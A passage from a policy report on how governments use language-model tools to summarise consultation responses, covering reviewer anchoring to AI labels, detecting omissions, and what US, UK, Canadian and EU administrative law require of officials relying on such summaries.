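Expert reviewers also miss errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted omissions and a similar share of the factual errors. Models may be worse than human reviewers at catching omissions. The models tested in the 2026 paper had particular trouble noticing what AI-written clinical notes had left out, and none of the five remedies the researchers tried made them reliable.

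### Anchoring

Anchoring can affect even people who read every word. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured it on material much like consultation responses, using 200 quotes from community conversations in New York about Covid and vaccines and 20 themes that community workers had drawn up. Five people labelled each quote without help. Other groups of five labelled the same quotes after seeing GPT-4's suggestions, shown as text, as text attributed to AI, or as choices already highlighted.

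| | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested labels that at least three of the five people chose | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| Suggested labels that all five people chose | 8% | 28% to 38% |
| GPT-4's average F1 score against the majority's labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Quotes labelled "basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 |

GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns, so its score rose only because people's labels moved closer to its own. The last row matters most for a consultation. A rare reason for getting vaccinated became nearly five times as common and tied for second place among the personal motives. An official would have drawn different conclusions about what mattered to people from the two sets of results.

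Naming AI as the source made little difference. Agreement among all five people was highest when the suggestions were already highlighted, the setup closest to Consult's pre-ticked boxes. People with suggestions didn't work faster, although they had to answer an extra question about how useful the suggestions were. They failed about as many attention checks as people without suggestions, so there's no sign that they had stopped reading. They mostly felt they understood the task better.

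Schroeder and colleagues' participants were online workers, and the themes were hard to apply, so people disagreed a lot even without help. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that experts might be better at resisting suggestions. Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Effect*, tested four policy experts on transcripts of interviews about AI policy in India. The experts' average agreement with GPT-4 (Cohen's kappa) was 0.44 when they worked alone and 0.72 when they saw its labels. One expert's agreement rose from 0.29 to 0.84, while another's rose only from 0.60 to 0.62. Each expert worked on different transcripts with and without help, so differences between the transcripts may explain some of these changes.

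The experts also worked more than twice as fast with suggestions, at 225 words a minute instead of 96, but part of this gain may come from accepting labels they would otherwise have thought about.

Choi and colleagues tested theme generation too. Two experts working without help combined their lists into 27 topics. The other two started from GPT-4's list of 22 and ended up with 12, mostly by merging or deleting its topics. All four then agreed on a final list of 20, five of which GPT-4 had missed. One was policing and surveillance, which took up a small part of the interviews but which the experts insisted on keeping. The study is tiny and the model is old, but it shows a risk for any team that starts by editing a tool's list, because people find it easier to judge the themes in front of them than to think of missing ones.

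Moving towards the model's answer isn't always a mistake. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (Zhang and He, 2026) compared five models with three trained coders on 2,560 messages from teachers and other educators. An expert who compared pairs of codings without knowing their source preferred the human one 51.5 per cent of the time and the model's 48.5 per cent, a difference small enough to be chance. Yet the models agreed with people much less than people agreed with one another, which a department would normally take as a sign that the models were worse. For several themes, the expert thought the human coders shared a bias and the models were right.

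Anchoring reviewers to the model's label may improve some labels and worsen others. Either way, the department loses an independent opinion. If 20 reviewers start from the same wrong label, they are likely to make the same mistake, and their agreement will look like evidence that the label is right.

### Which responses should a person check?

The Department for Transport hoped to use word probabilities to identify doubtful labels in CAT, which would remove the need to check every label. But the probabilities were close to 100 per cent even for labels that reviewers thought were wrong.

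When CAT asks whether a theme applies to a response, the model answers with a word such as "True". The probability attached to that word measures how likely it is to come next, given the instructions and the response, not how likely the label is to be right. If the model misses the sarcasm in response 9, "Another brilliant idea from the council", it may give "True" a probability close to 1 when asked whether the response expresses support. An official who checked only low-confidence labels would then not see the error.

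The department's alternative, flagging responses on which CAT's runs disagree, would require almost no extra processing because CAT already makes several runs. CAT could also flag themes that cause a lot of disagreement, which may mean their descriptions are vague.

There is some evidence that disagreement between models can help identify which responses people should check. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) sorted texts by how much different models disagreed about them. Human experts agreed with one another 93 per cent of the time on texts where the models mostly agreed, but only 60 per cent of the time where the models disagreed.

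Checking only the answers on which the runs disagree could save a lot of time. Checking all 25,600 answers to one driving-test question at 19 seconds each would take 135 hours. If the runs disagreed on 5 per cent, checking those 1,280 answers for a full minute each would take about 21 hours.

This approach has two weaknesses. Experts often disagree about the flagged responses too, so a single reviewer may be no more accurate than the tool, and a second person should check them. The approach also misses any mistake that every run makes. If all the runs take response 9 literally, for example, it won't be sent to a reviewer. Models tend to repeat their own answers, so running one model three times will flag much less than comparing three different models.

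### Is reading part of deciding?

Another objection is that officials should read what people wrote, because reading and replying can change their minds. Better checks would make the labels more accurate but wouldn't answer this objection.

Aida makes this argument about American rulemaking, where agencies must reply to important comments in writing. Until recently, a detailed reply was good evidence that someone had thought about the comment, because nobody could write one otherwise. A model can now produce the reply without anyone thinking about the comment. She imagines the US housing department using AI to analyse comments and draft answers, with a person reviewing each draft. The public might receive fuller and more individual replies, although perhaps nobody at the department had read even the best comments in full or discussed them with a colleague.

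Aida compares replying to comments to teaching, in which people often discover a gap in their understanding halfway through an explanation. Critics object that agencies are already too attached to their proposals by the time they ask for comments. She answers that the doubts an employee may develop while writing a rebuttal can still shift a fixed position, and that those doubts may never arise if AI writes the first draft.

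Her account of how people think is plausible, but she doesn't measure how often officials change their minds this way. Her argument is a serious objection to the pilot at the EPA's Denver office, where AI drafts the replies. It is much weaker against Consult and CAT, because officials still write the report and choose the quotations. Ticking boxes beside 600 answers about parking probably doesn't lead officials to reconsider the policy either.

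Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, are more favourable to summarising. They argue that using models to summarise consultation responses is compatible with democratic values and could support them by letting governments take in contributions from many more people. They also think that citizens have reasons to take part in politics themselves and shouldn't hand this over to a model, but this doesn't require officials to read every response.

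Their support depends on the summaries being accurate, and they would hold a model to a higher standard than a person, partly because a single model can repeat the same bias across many consultations. They also point out that human summarisers can answer for their mistakes. If a coder left out the minibus, the council could ask the coder why, but if CAT left it out, the council could ask the official who approved the list, who may never have seen the response. A contractor's coder might not remember the response either, so this advantage is greatest when a small team does the work itself.

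People on the losing side of a decision also need to trust the summary. Lazar and Manuali argue that if its accuracy is easy to challenge, the people it disfavours have a ready reason to reject the outcome. A Mill Street shopkeeper is more likely to accept the closure if the council can show that someone understood the objection about cement.

The officials who do this work are divided about using AI. Erickson's *AI and Public Comment* reports on 26 interviews with staff of American state and federal agencies about public comments on environmental rules. They hoped AI would save time, reduce errors and help them consider the public's views better. Their worries included the time needed to verify its output, the loss of writing and critical thinking skills, and pressure to do more work instead of better work.

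One interviewee did not want to give up human contact with people's concerns "to save work time". Another used AI to find relevant passages in letters and then read them, and thought this did more justice to the public than working without AI. The interviews don't show how common either view is. With the second interviewee's method, officials still read, but they use AI to decide where to start.

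The strongest reply to Aida is that ministers have always relied on digests, as did most of the officials Colson and Geeson interviewed. When software replaced a contractor who had coded the responses, policymakers lost little direct contact with the public. If a team had coded only a sample, nobody had read the other responses anyway.

The loss is greater for a team that used to read everything itself. Its members could tell a minister that an objection kept coming up in an odd form, or that several angry letters described the same junction. Such observations can be useful even if nobody records them as themes, but somebody has to have read the letters. Reading also takes less time than it might seem once staff no longer have to code the answers. The 154,000 answers to the driving-test consultation contain about 4.3 million words, which one person could read in roughly 300 hours, or eight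 working weeks. Many of those answers repeat one another, so a department may reasonably decide to read only a few thousand.

Supporters also say officials can spend the time they save on the harder responses. The Independent Water Commission did something similar when its policy experts read the long submissions individually while Consult helped with the rest. This seems a better use of experts' time than checking thousands of short answers at 19 seconds each. But managers can also use the time saved to shrink teams or speed up decisions, as Erickson's interviewees feared.

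A department that wants its officials to keep reading therefore has to set aside time for it and let them read beyond what the tool picks out. If the tool has missed the minibus, an official who opens only the responses labelled "access for disabled and ill people" will not see response 6.

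## What does administrative law require of officials who rely on a summary?

American and British law both allow ministers and agency heads to work from a summary of consultation responses instead of reading them all. But the summary must let them consider what people said, and a court can overturn a decision if it didn't. American agencies must also answer the important points in writing, which makes an overlooked response easier to discover there than in Britain.

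### Considering and answering comments in the United States

The Administrative Procedure Act requires "consideration of the relevant matter presented" and a "concise general statement" of a rule's basis and purpose, but it doesn't mention replies to comments. Courts developed the duty to reply because they can't tell whether an agency considered a serious objection unless the agency explains why it rejected the objection.

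The duty covers only significant comments. In *Home Box Office v. FCC* (1977), a federal appeals court in Washington described these as comments that raise a relevant point and would, if correct, require the agency to change its proposal. If Mill Street were a federal matter, the traffic count in response 8 and the wheelchair user's need for a taxi stop would probably qualify, but "Mend the potholes first" wouldn't. An agency can answer similar comments together, so a thousand copies of a campaign letter need only one reply.

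Courts can also set aside a rule they find arbitrary. The main test comes from *State Farm* (1983), in which a regulator had dropped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts without considering whether to require airbags alone. The Supreme Court said a decision is arbitrary if, among other things, the agency ignores an important aspect of the problem or gives an explanation that contradicts the evidence in front of it. An agency can do either by accident if nobody notices a comment.

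The Supreme Court enforced these duties strictly in *Ohio v. EPA* (2024). It paused an Environmental Protection Agency plan to reduce air pollution that crosses state lines, because the agency had probably failed to properly answer the objection that the plan might no longer make sense if some states dropped out. The justices split 5–4, and the dissenters doubted that anyone had raised the objection clearly enough to require an answer.

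Theme counts are a poor guide to legal risk. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* points out that a single rule may attract thousands of significant comments, and that a court may strike the rule down if the agency fails to respond to them. Suppose the comments on a rule contain 200 distinct significant points and a tool finds each one 99 per cent of the time. If its errors are independent, there is an 87 per cent chance that it misses at least one. That omission would barely change the tool's F1 score, but an opponent could challenge the rule in court over it.

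Opponents may also find omissions more easily now. American agencies publish most comments online, so a law firm can have a language model compare them with the agency's published replies and list any objection that seems to have no answer. Until recently, only a well-funded opponent could search a very large set of comments that thoroughly.

Agencies have a strong incentive to let software draft their replies to public comments. Phillips and Moffa (2026), in *Regulatory History and Judicial Review*, contrast the "concise" statement that Congress asked for with the very long explanations that agencies now publish, and attribute the growth to doctrines that judges created. Courts judge a rule on the reasons the agency gave at the time, so agencies try to include every reason and every reply in the document.

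### The warning about "severely skewed" summaries

The American ruling that lawyers cite on summaries of comments is *National Small Shipments Traffic Conference, Inc. v. Interstate Commerce Commission* (1984), from the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court that also decided *Home Box Office*. The commission regulated freight rates. Its old formula allocated the cost of loading and unloading at truck terminals by weight, although a worker doesn't take twice as long to find and move a 200-pound shipment as a 100-pound one. A new formula put more of the cost on small shipments. Trade associations whose members sent small packages faced potential rate increases of several hundred million dollars, and they sued.

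One of their complaints was that the Bureau of Accounts, the office responsible for the study that supported the new formula, had hidden criticism from the commissioners. Four other offices or sections had expressed serious doubts about the study in writing.

Before rejecting the complaint, the court explained that commissioners may leave the detailed reading to staff and rely on their summaries, and that courts won't normally hear complaints that a summary was imperfect. But it said that dependence on "severely skewed staff summaries" may breach the duty to consider comments. For example, if staff systematically removed every mention of comments opposing the agency's decision, the court said, the commissioners would fail in their duty unless they took steps of their own to learn what the staff had withheld.

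People who comment therefore have a right to have their comments reach the decision-makers "in at least summary form". This right doesn't cover the opinions of junior staff, which managers may filter out as long as they don't remove the public's comments too.

The associations lost because the commissioners plainly knew about the criticism. In 1981 the commission had published a notice saying that most comments criticised both the study and the proposals, and its final decision answered each concern. The bureau had persuaded the other offices by answering their doubts with further analysis, not by concealing those doubts.

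The court didn't have to decide how skewed a summary must be to break the law, because the commissioners had seen the criticism. Jordan Ascher and John Lewis of Governing for Impact, an American legal policy group, rely on the passage in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, their essay on human involvement in rulemaking, but accept that its limits are "far from clear".

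A footnote in the 1984 opinion says that the distortion it warns about could result from negligence as well as deliberate bias, so someone challenging an AI summary wouldn't have to prove that anyone wanted the software to leave out objections. But another footnote says that courts won't examine officials' thinking without strong evidence of bad faith or other misconduct.

A challenger might also struggle to obtain the summary. The same D.C. Circuit opinion discussed an earlier ruling in which the court let the Environmental Protection Agency withhold staff summaries from a freedom of information request because they were part of the agency's internal deliberations. The court allowed this even though the summaries described the evidence inaccurately. An agency would probably make the same argument about a tool's list of themes.

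The word "skewed" also suggests that the direction of the errors matters. A tool that overlooks one comment in ten, from supporters and opponents alike, is inaccurate but probably not severely skewed. A tool that mistakes polite objections for support could be severely skewed even with a higher F1 score, because its errors all favour the proposal. An agency that told a model to "rebut and reject all critical comments", as in Aida's imagined example, would be in a worse position still, because the instruction would be evidence of where the skew came from.

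### Does an agency have to explain its tool?

American courts have long required agencies to explain the computer models behind their rules. According to Ascher's *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, an agency must disclose the "critical factual material" that supports a proposed rule and explain the assumptions and methods it used to prepare a model. The courts have also required agencies to defend any part of a model that someone challenges and to recognise the model's limits.

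Ascher and Lewis apply the same reasoning to language models. An agency that relies on one would have to explain how it chose the model, what instructions it gave, how it checked the output and why it trusts the results. They think that approving the output of a tool known to make errors, without such an explanation, would be arbitrary.

This step from one kind of model to the other is open to question. A traditional computer model usually supplies evidence for the rule itself, such as a forecast of pollution or cost, whereas a tool that sorts comments helps officials find evidence that others have supplied. Disclosure is also difficult to time, because agencies disclose their evidence so the public can comment on it before the rule is final, but they can't finish sorting the comments until the comment period ends. Letting the public examine the results would require another round of comment.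 Ascher accepts that the disclosure duties, as lawyers now understand them, may not cover every use of AI.

An agency that used the tool's output as a reason for the rule would be easier to challenge. If it justified the rule partly by saying that 80 per cent of commenters supported it, that figure would be part of the evidence, and the public could reasonably ask how the agency had produced it.

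People can also ask about an agency's use of AI while the comment period is still open. Governing for Impact did this in a comment on a proposed rule about the status of some federal employees, asking which product the agency had used, what instructions staff had given it, what it had produced and how staff had checked the results. Ascher argues that the agency probably has to give a reasoned response to such a comment, even if it doesn't have to hand over everything requested.

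The trucking case also suggests how an agency might defend an imperfect tool. The commission's study had a serious flaw. It recorded individual movements on the loading platform rather than whole shipments, so staff had to estimate the number of shipments. The commission showed that two other ways of estimating that number gave the same relative handling times, and the D.C. Circuit accepted the result. The court added that the associations could have argued that all three methods were biased in the same direction, but had not.

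An agency could similarly show that people who hadn't seen the tool's labels, or a very different model, had produced much the same results. Running the same model three times would be a weaker defence because the runs are likely to share mistakes, so a challenger could make the argument that the trucking associations missed.

### How much must a person do?

Ascher and Lewis argue that American law already requires a minimum of human involvement. They are mainly concerned about agencies that let a model choose a policy, justify it and answer the objections, while officials merely approve the result. They argue that these officials never carry out the reasoning that the Administrative Procedure Act requires. The Act requires agencies to consider the relevant material before acting, and the Supreme Court requires them to examine the data and explain their choice. An official who approves a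 machine's reasons in a few minutes does neither. Their example is a plan by the Department of Government Efficiency that allowed 12 minutes for a person to review each proposal to remove rules, and a hundredth of a second for each comment.

They also suggest that models with one-sided instructions could change how courts judge whether an official has an open mind. A court can disqualify an official from a rulemaking if there is clear and convincing evidence that the official has an "unalterably closed mind" on matters critical to the outcome. As far as they know, no case has ever met that standard, since even an opinionated person remains free to change their mind. But a model with one-sided instructions may be unable to concede that a critic is right or to pass an unexpected point up to a manager.

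The argument about reasons is stronger than the one about closed minds. A court applying the existing test for a closed mind looks at the official, and an open-minded official can use a badly instructed tool. The tool's instructions would be better evidence of a skewed summary than of a closed mind.

American law gives agencies broad discretion over how to deal with comments, as Ascher and Lewis acknowledge. Courts also apply a presumption of regularity, under which judges normally accept an agency's account of the process it followed and the reasons it acted on (Kranz 2025, *When Government Gets It Right*). This lets the people in charge rely on staff to manage large numbers of comments, but it doesn't lead courts to assume that the resulting decision is reasonable or lawful.

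Agencies can also point out that they have long used outsiders for this kind of work. In the trucking case, the commission had hired a private statistician to reanalyse the data, and the D.C. Circuit treated him as the equivalent of regular staff even though his contract paperwork was in disarray. An agency could argue that a contractor who runs a language model has the same status. The comparison is reasonable for the contractor's staff, but it doesn't establish that the model's output is reliable.

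A challenger who wants to go beyond an agency's own explanation of its decision needs clear evidence that something went wrong. Kranz lists sources that litigants use, including public statements that contradict the official explanation, documents released under freedom of information law, an unusually fast decision, and objections or resignations by career staff. If the evidence is strong enough, a court may order the agency to hand over more documents or have its officials answer questions under oath.

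AI tools could supply some of this evidence. Nobody recorded how long officials spent on each letter when they read them on paper, but the Incubator for AI could report how long people spent checking Consult's labels. If an agency's system logged an official approving 3,000 draft replies in an hour, the log would be hard to reconcile with the agency's claim to have carefully considered every comment. A log showing that staff spent hours on the difficult replies would help the agency.

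Ascher and Lewis concede that the extreme case may never arise, since agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency say that people will supervise comment processing throughout. Ascher and Lewis leave open how far the minimum applies when software only sorts the comments, and expect litigation and regulation to settle it. An agency whose staff use labels to find comments, then read and answer the significant ones themselves, seems to meet any minimum that the existing cases support. Using a model to draft replies for officials to approve raises a much harder question because, as Aida argues, the replies wouldn't show that anybody had thought about the comments.

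An agency that promises human review also takes on some legal risk, because agencies must ordinarily follow their own procedures, even those that no law required them to adopt. The trucking commission had temporarily barred the staff who ran its study from advising on the final decision, and the associations said that some of those staff had broken the ban. The D.C. Circuit found little evidence of this and said any breach would have been harmless, partly because the commission later lifted the ban and could have let the same staff do the work then. Breaking a promise that a person would read every comment might be harder to excuse, because that promise protects the people who commented.

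### The Gunning principles in Britain

British courts ask whether a public body consulted fairly, both when a statute requires the consultation and when the body chose to hold one. British law has no general rule that the body must answer each significant response.

The usual test for a fair consultation comes from *Gunning*, a 1985 case about school closures in Brent. The public body must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage, give enough reasons for people to respond intelligently, allow enough time, and conscientiously take the responses into account before it decides. The Supreme Court endorsed these four requirements in *Moseley v Haringey* (2014). Haringey council had asked residents about cuts to council tax support without telling them it could avoid the cuts by, for example, raising the tax or using its reserves. The court found the consultation unfair but didn't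 order the council to run it again.

In *Moseley*, the council had told the public too little. A faulty summary of responses would usually raise a different issue, whether the decision-maker conscientiously considered them. The decision-maker must approach the responses with an open mind, but doesn't have to read them all or agree with the majority. A claimant rarely has direct evidence of how seriously an official took the responses, and a published report that mentions the main objections usually looks like evidence that someone took them seriously.

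The requirement to give enough reasons might also affect AI tools, but mainly when the public body used a model to develop the proposal. The barristers' association ALBA quotes *Gunning*, under which the reasons must allow "intelligent consideration and an intelligent response". In a 2008 case, a drug company complained that NICE, the body that assesses treatments for the health service in England, had given it only a read-only copy of the computer model behind a decision on its drug. According to the Legal Action Group's case summary, *R (Eisai Ltd) v NICE*, the Court of Appeal held that fairness required NICE to release the full model so that the company could look for faults. Administrative inconvenience wasn't normally a good enough reason to refuse.

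The company could show that the model had shaped the decision it was contesting. A respondent who wanted to examine CAT or Consult would have to show that the tool's labels had a similar influence, which would be difficult if officials had used them only to find responses to read. The claim would be more plausible if a minister had justified the policy by citing the percentage of responses that raised a theme.

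Consultees can also prove a serious fault and still lose. In 2017 the High Court heard challenges to funding cuts for community pharmacies in England. Chemist+Druggist's *PSNC and NPA's court appeals against pharmacy funding cuts 'dismissed'* reports that Mr Justice Collins criticised the health department's "significant" failure to disclose the material behind its proposals, but dismissed the claims "with regret". The pharmacists' appeals also failed. According to Pharmacy Magazine's *Judicial review aftermath*, the undisclosed material included an analysis that put pharmacies' operating margins at about 15 per cent, a figure that others have since discredited. The judge also found that a letter had given the prime minister inaccurate information about what pharmacies cost. A department that published a slightly inaccurate AI summary could reasonably expect similar tolerance from the courts.

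### What a minister has to know

Under the Carltona principle in British law, officials can exercise a minister's powers in the minister's name. The principle dates from a wartime case about requisitioning a factory. FTB Chambers (2020), a group of barristers, explain that the court's reason was that no minister could personally attend to so many functions. The principle covers officials, and nothing in it allows a minister to hand a decision to software. Sorting responses isn't a decision of that kind, so a department can use a tool for it, just as it can use a contractor.

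In *National Association of Health Stores v Department of Health* (2005), the Court of Appeal held that a minister who decides personally is not automatically treated as knowing whatever the department knows. The claimants, who were challenging a ban on a herbal remedy, still lost because the minister did not have to consider the detail that officials had left out.

In *Friends of the Earth v Secretary of State for Business* (2022), the claimants succeeded in arguing before the High Court that the minister's briefing had left out information he needed. The Climate Change Act required him to prepare policies that would enable the country to meet its limits on greenhouse gas emissions. Officials had calculated how much many of the individual policies would contribute, but their briefing gave him only the combined effect. The total fell 5 per cent short of the reductions required, and the briefing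 didn't explain which other policies would make up the difference.

The minister was entitled to rely partly on judgement to fill the gap. But the court held that he had to consider each policy's contribution, and he couldn't do so without the figures. The Act gave the duty to him, not his officials, so it didn't matter that the department had the information. The court ordered him to put a new report before Parliament. The claimants hadn't asked it to cancel the strategy.

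A consultation dashboard can leave a minister in the same position. The department may hold every response, but a minister who receives only a page of percentages doesn't know what the responses contain. The ruling is a limited precedent because it depended on the wording of the Climate Change Act. For most policies, a court would ask whether the missing information was so obviously important that any reasonable minister would have considered it. Another response repeating a familiar complaint wouldn't meet that test.

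In its full judgment, the High Court (2022) also observed that people have to use judgement to build a model, choose its inputs and interpret its results, even though the output is a number. The minister's own judgement should be "informed, but not circumscribed" by that number. The same is true of a figure such as "19 per cent raised cost", which depends on how somebody worded the theme and merged it with others.

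British courts give experts extra latitude on scientific and technical predictions. A department would find it harder to justify the same latitude for its theme counts, because a judge can read a consultation response and see whether the summary describes it fairly, but can't easily check a forecast of emissions in the 2030s.

### Summaries and the equality duty

Section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 also requires British public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between different groups. The duty protects people by characteristics such as disability, race, sex and age, and a problem can matter under it even if few people raise it.

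In *Bracking v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2013), the Court of Appeal overturned the government's decision to close the Independent Living Fund because of how officials had summarised a consultation for the minister. The fund helped severely disabled people pay for care at home, and many responses warned that people could lose their independence. The minister knew that respondents objected, but the court found that the briefing hadn't given her an adequate sense of how serious the consequences might be, so she couldn't have had due regard to the effect on disabled people.

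Officials wrote that briefing themselves, and a list of themes could easily have the same fault. The label "Concerns about care" might be correct for every response and still give a minister too little information.

The ruling gave disabled people a better-informed decision, but it didn't save the fund. The government reconsidered, reached the same decision in 2014, and won when claimants challenged it again.

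Officials sometimes fail to carry out an equality assessment at all. In the 2022 climate case, the government accepted that it hadn't done one for its strategy on heating buildings. The High Court formally declared this, and nobody asked it to cancel the strategy.

On Mill Street, the council would have to consider disabled people even if nobody had mentioned them. But responses 6 and 7 describe specific harms to a patient travelling to dialysis and a wheelchair user who needs a taxi at the pharmacy door. If a councillor voted for the closure after reading only that "some residents raised concerns about access", a court might ask whether the councillor understood what the closure would do. The council would find it much harder to defend a report that left out access altogether.

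### One missing response under American and British law

Suppose a government proposes that every van delivering medicines must carry a sensor that reports the temperature over the mobile network once a minute. It receives 9,000 responses, mostly about cost. A courier in a mountain valley attaches a log showing that her van has no signal for 40 per cent of its route. No approved sensor can store readings and send them later, so she would break the rule on every trip. Nobody else raises this problem. She also mentions the price of the sensor, so the summarising tool labels her response "cost of equipment". The report lists cost as a concern of some respondents, and the government adopts the rule unchanged.

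In the United States, the courier's comment is almost certainly significant, because the agency would have to change the rule if her log is right. Her lawyer can compare the comment with the agency's published explanation and show that the explanation discusses prices but never mentions signal. The court doesn't need to know whether a language model, a contractor or an official lost the comment. The presumption of regularity does little to help the agency, because it concerns the process and not whether the rule makes sense. The agency also can't repair the omission by giving the court an answer it didn't give when it made the rule.

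The agency could still argue that the comment was too vague to require an answer, which would be plausible if the courier had written only that "signal is poor round here". It could also argue that the omission was harmless, perhaps because the rule already exempted remote areas. On the facts given, both arguments would probably fail, and the court would send the rule back to the agency and might strike it down.

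The warning about skewed summaries would matter more if staff had found the comment and published a weak reply, but the agency head who approved the rule had seen only the list of themes. The courier could then argue that the person who made the decision never saw her point. This claim would be much weaker than an argument that the reply itself was unreasonable, because one omission among 9,000 comments is far less serious than staff systematically removing criticism.

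In Britain, the courier has a similar complaint, but it is harder to prove. The government's published response doesn't mention signal, but that doesn't show that officials overlooked her point, because the department didn't have to respond to every comment and officials could have considered hers and dismissed it. She normally has at most three months to bring a claim. Once she does, the government must be candid with the court about how it made the decision, and its account should reveal what the minister's briefing contained.

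If the briefing mentioned only cost, she could argue that the government hadn't conscientiously considered her response and that the minister had missed something obviously important. The department couldn't defend itself by saying that her log was available on the dashboard, because the minister isn't treated as knowing what the department holds. Its case would be weaker still if no official had read the log either.

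The court would then have to consider whether the mistake had made a difference, because it must normally refuse a remedy if the outcome would very probably have been much the same without it. A department would struggle to show that it would have kept a rule that some couriers couldn't obey. The minister would probably have to decide again, with the log in the briefing.

Neither court would be likely to treat the software as the central issue. If officials had read a random sample of 200 responses by hand, they would have had only about a 2 per cent chance of seeing the courier's, and her legal arguments would have been much the same. A tool that processed every response would have had a better chance of finding the problem, but that wouldn't excuse the government if the tool missed it.

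### Canada and the European Union

Canadian governments have a constitutional duty to consult Indigenous peoples that goes well beyond ordinary public consultation. The Supreme Court of Canada held in *Haida Nation v British Columbia* (2004) that the duty arises when a government knows that an Indigenous right may exist and is considering something that could harm it. The stronger the claim and the more serious the possible harm, the more the government must do.

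An accurate summary can't satisfy the duty to consult where that duty requires dialogue. In *Tsleil-Waututh Nation v Canada* (2018), the Federal Court of Appeal overturned the approval of a major oil pipeline expansion. In the last stage of consultation, government representatives had mostly recorded Indigenous communities' concerns and passed them to the decision-makers. The court found this inadequate because the communities were entitled to a response and a genuine discussion of possible changes. This stricter requirement doesn't apply to a general exercise such as the industry ministry's consultation on its AI strategy.

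The European Union's treaties require the Commission to consult widely, and EU laws must state the reasons for them. But the Commission has no general duty to answer each significant comment, as American agencies do. It adopted minimum standards for consultation in 2002 but deliberately did not make them legally binding. Someone whose response was left out of a summary would therefore find it hard to challenge the resulting law on that ground alone.

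The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that help decide who receives public benefits. It doesn't class systems that sort consultation responses as high-risk. The Act also requires organisations to disclose when they publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest. This doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it, so a department whose officials edit and sign the report wouldn't normally have to disclose its use of AI under this rule.

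European data protection law restricts decisions that a computer makes about a person without human involvement, if they have legal or similarly serious effects on that person. Labelling a consultation response doesn't usually decide anything about its author. A wrong label may lead to an unworkable rule that the courier has to obey, but the rule would apply to everyone who delivers medicines. British data protection law, which Parliament amended in 2025, also concerns decisions about individuals.

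The ordinary data protection rules still apply to the text of the responses. Response 6 reveals that somebody's mother is on dialysis, and European and British law give health information special protection. A council therefore needs a legal basis for putting that sentence through a language model, even though the law on automated decisions doesn't cover what the model does with it.

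## Which safeguards answer which risks?

The law lets public bodies decide most details of how they check AI summaries. Each available safeguard catches only some errors. For example, publishing a model's instructions would not reveal that its list of themes left out a taxi stop raised by a wheelchair user on Mill Street.

### Telling respondents in advance

A council can put a notice on the consultation form saying that a language model will sort the responses and explaining what officials will do with the results. This costs almost nothing and gives people a chance to object. The Australian government, for example, allowed respondents to opt out of AI analysis. A notice may also change how people write. Someone who would have opened with a campaign slogan and then mentioned the dialysis minibus might mention the minibus first.

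The wording of an AI disclosure needs care. In research for the Department for Transport's *Using AI in consultations and correspondence* (2023), members of the public compared three notices for letters drafted with AI. They preferred the one that gave efficiency as the reason for using AI and promised that a person had "fully checked" the letter. The department couldn't honestly have made that promise about its driving-test consultation, because a researcher checked only a small sample of the labels that software gave to the answers. It could accurately have written, "Software will label every answer, and staff will check a sample."

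A notice that AI will analyse responses might also put people off responding. Some participants raised this in *How does the public feel about AI analysing UK government consultation responses?*, a 2025 study by Nesta, a British innovation foundation, of attitudes to the AI tool Consult. Nesta advises departments to tell people anyway, and to monitor how many people respond and how varied they are. A notice doesn't correct errors, so it is useful mainly alongside other safeguards.

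### Publishing the responses, themes and instructions

Publishing the responses, as American agencies mostly do, lets outsiders look for what the summary missed. The main obstacle elsewhere is privacy, and removing names may not be enough. In a small town, neighbours could probably identify a woman who mentions taking the Saturday minibus to dialysis. Checking 10,000 responses for such details, at a minute each, would take an official about 167 hours. A department could reduce this work by asking on the form for permission to publish, publishing organisations' submissions in full, and giving researchers supervised access to the rest.

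The list of themes is much easier to publish because it contains little personal information. It would be most useful if it included every theme with its count, as well as the themes that officials merged or deleted and their reasons. The Department for Transport already asks officials to justify each final theme with a comment when they review CAT's list, so much of this material exists. A reader could then see that "traffic on Orchard Road" had been on the list until an official removed it.

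Publishing the model version and the instructions it was given guards against slanted instructions. Publication let outsiders spot the uneven rules that New Zealand's regulation ministry gave its model. But outsiders can't see any earlier versions that officials tried and discarded, so a department should also save a dated copy of the instructions before anyone sees the counts and record any later changes.

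Publishing a model's instructions while a consultation is open could help people manipulate the results. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* allows British bodies to withhold information that would let people game a process. The risk of gaming is a good reason to keep bot-detection rules private, but a weak reason to withhold the model's instructions for identifying themes after the consultation closes.

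### Tracing each claim to the responses

Response numbers after each claim, like the links in PlanAI's reports, and automatic quotation checks make doubtful statements easier to verify. According to DSIT, Consult also gives a reason for each label. These reasons are easier to read than bare labels, but the model writes them, so a plausible reason can make a wrong label more convincing.

Traceability works well against invented claims but poorly against omissions, because a missing point has no claim to trace. To find omissions, a department could also list the responses that no sentence in the report draws on. For Mill Street, that list would include the traffic count if the official had deleted its theme. Code can produce the list in seconds, but someone has to read it, and in a large consultation it would be very long.

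### A blind test on the same consultation

Because accuracy varies so much between consultations, the most informative blind test uses a sample of the responses the department is about to analyse. For each theme, the department then compares the tool's labels with those assigned by people.

The Department for Transport's coding of one transport strategy question is an example to follow. Two researchers measured how well they agreed before one of them finished the sample alone. But neither the department nor DSIT requires a blind test before each use.

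Coding a sample by hand takes a modest amount of staff time. In DSIT's 2024 test, people took six hours to label 600 responses, or 36 seconds each if that was the time for one person. At that speed, two people coding 200 answers each would need four hours in total. A consultation with ten open questions would need about 40 hours, plus time to settle disagreements.

A sample of 200 answers can reveal a badly misunderstood theme, like theme A in the Scottish consultation, but it can't measure accuracy precisely. If 20 of the 200 answers mention a theme and the tool finds 18, the true share it finds could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 97 per cent. A point made by one respondent in 200 would appear about once in the sample, which is too few to test. If officials reword a theme because of the results, they need a fresh sample to check the new wording.

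### Reading some submissions in full

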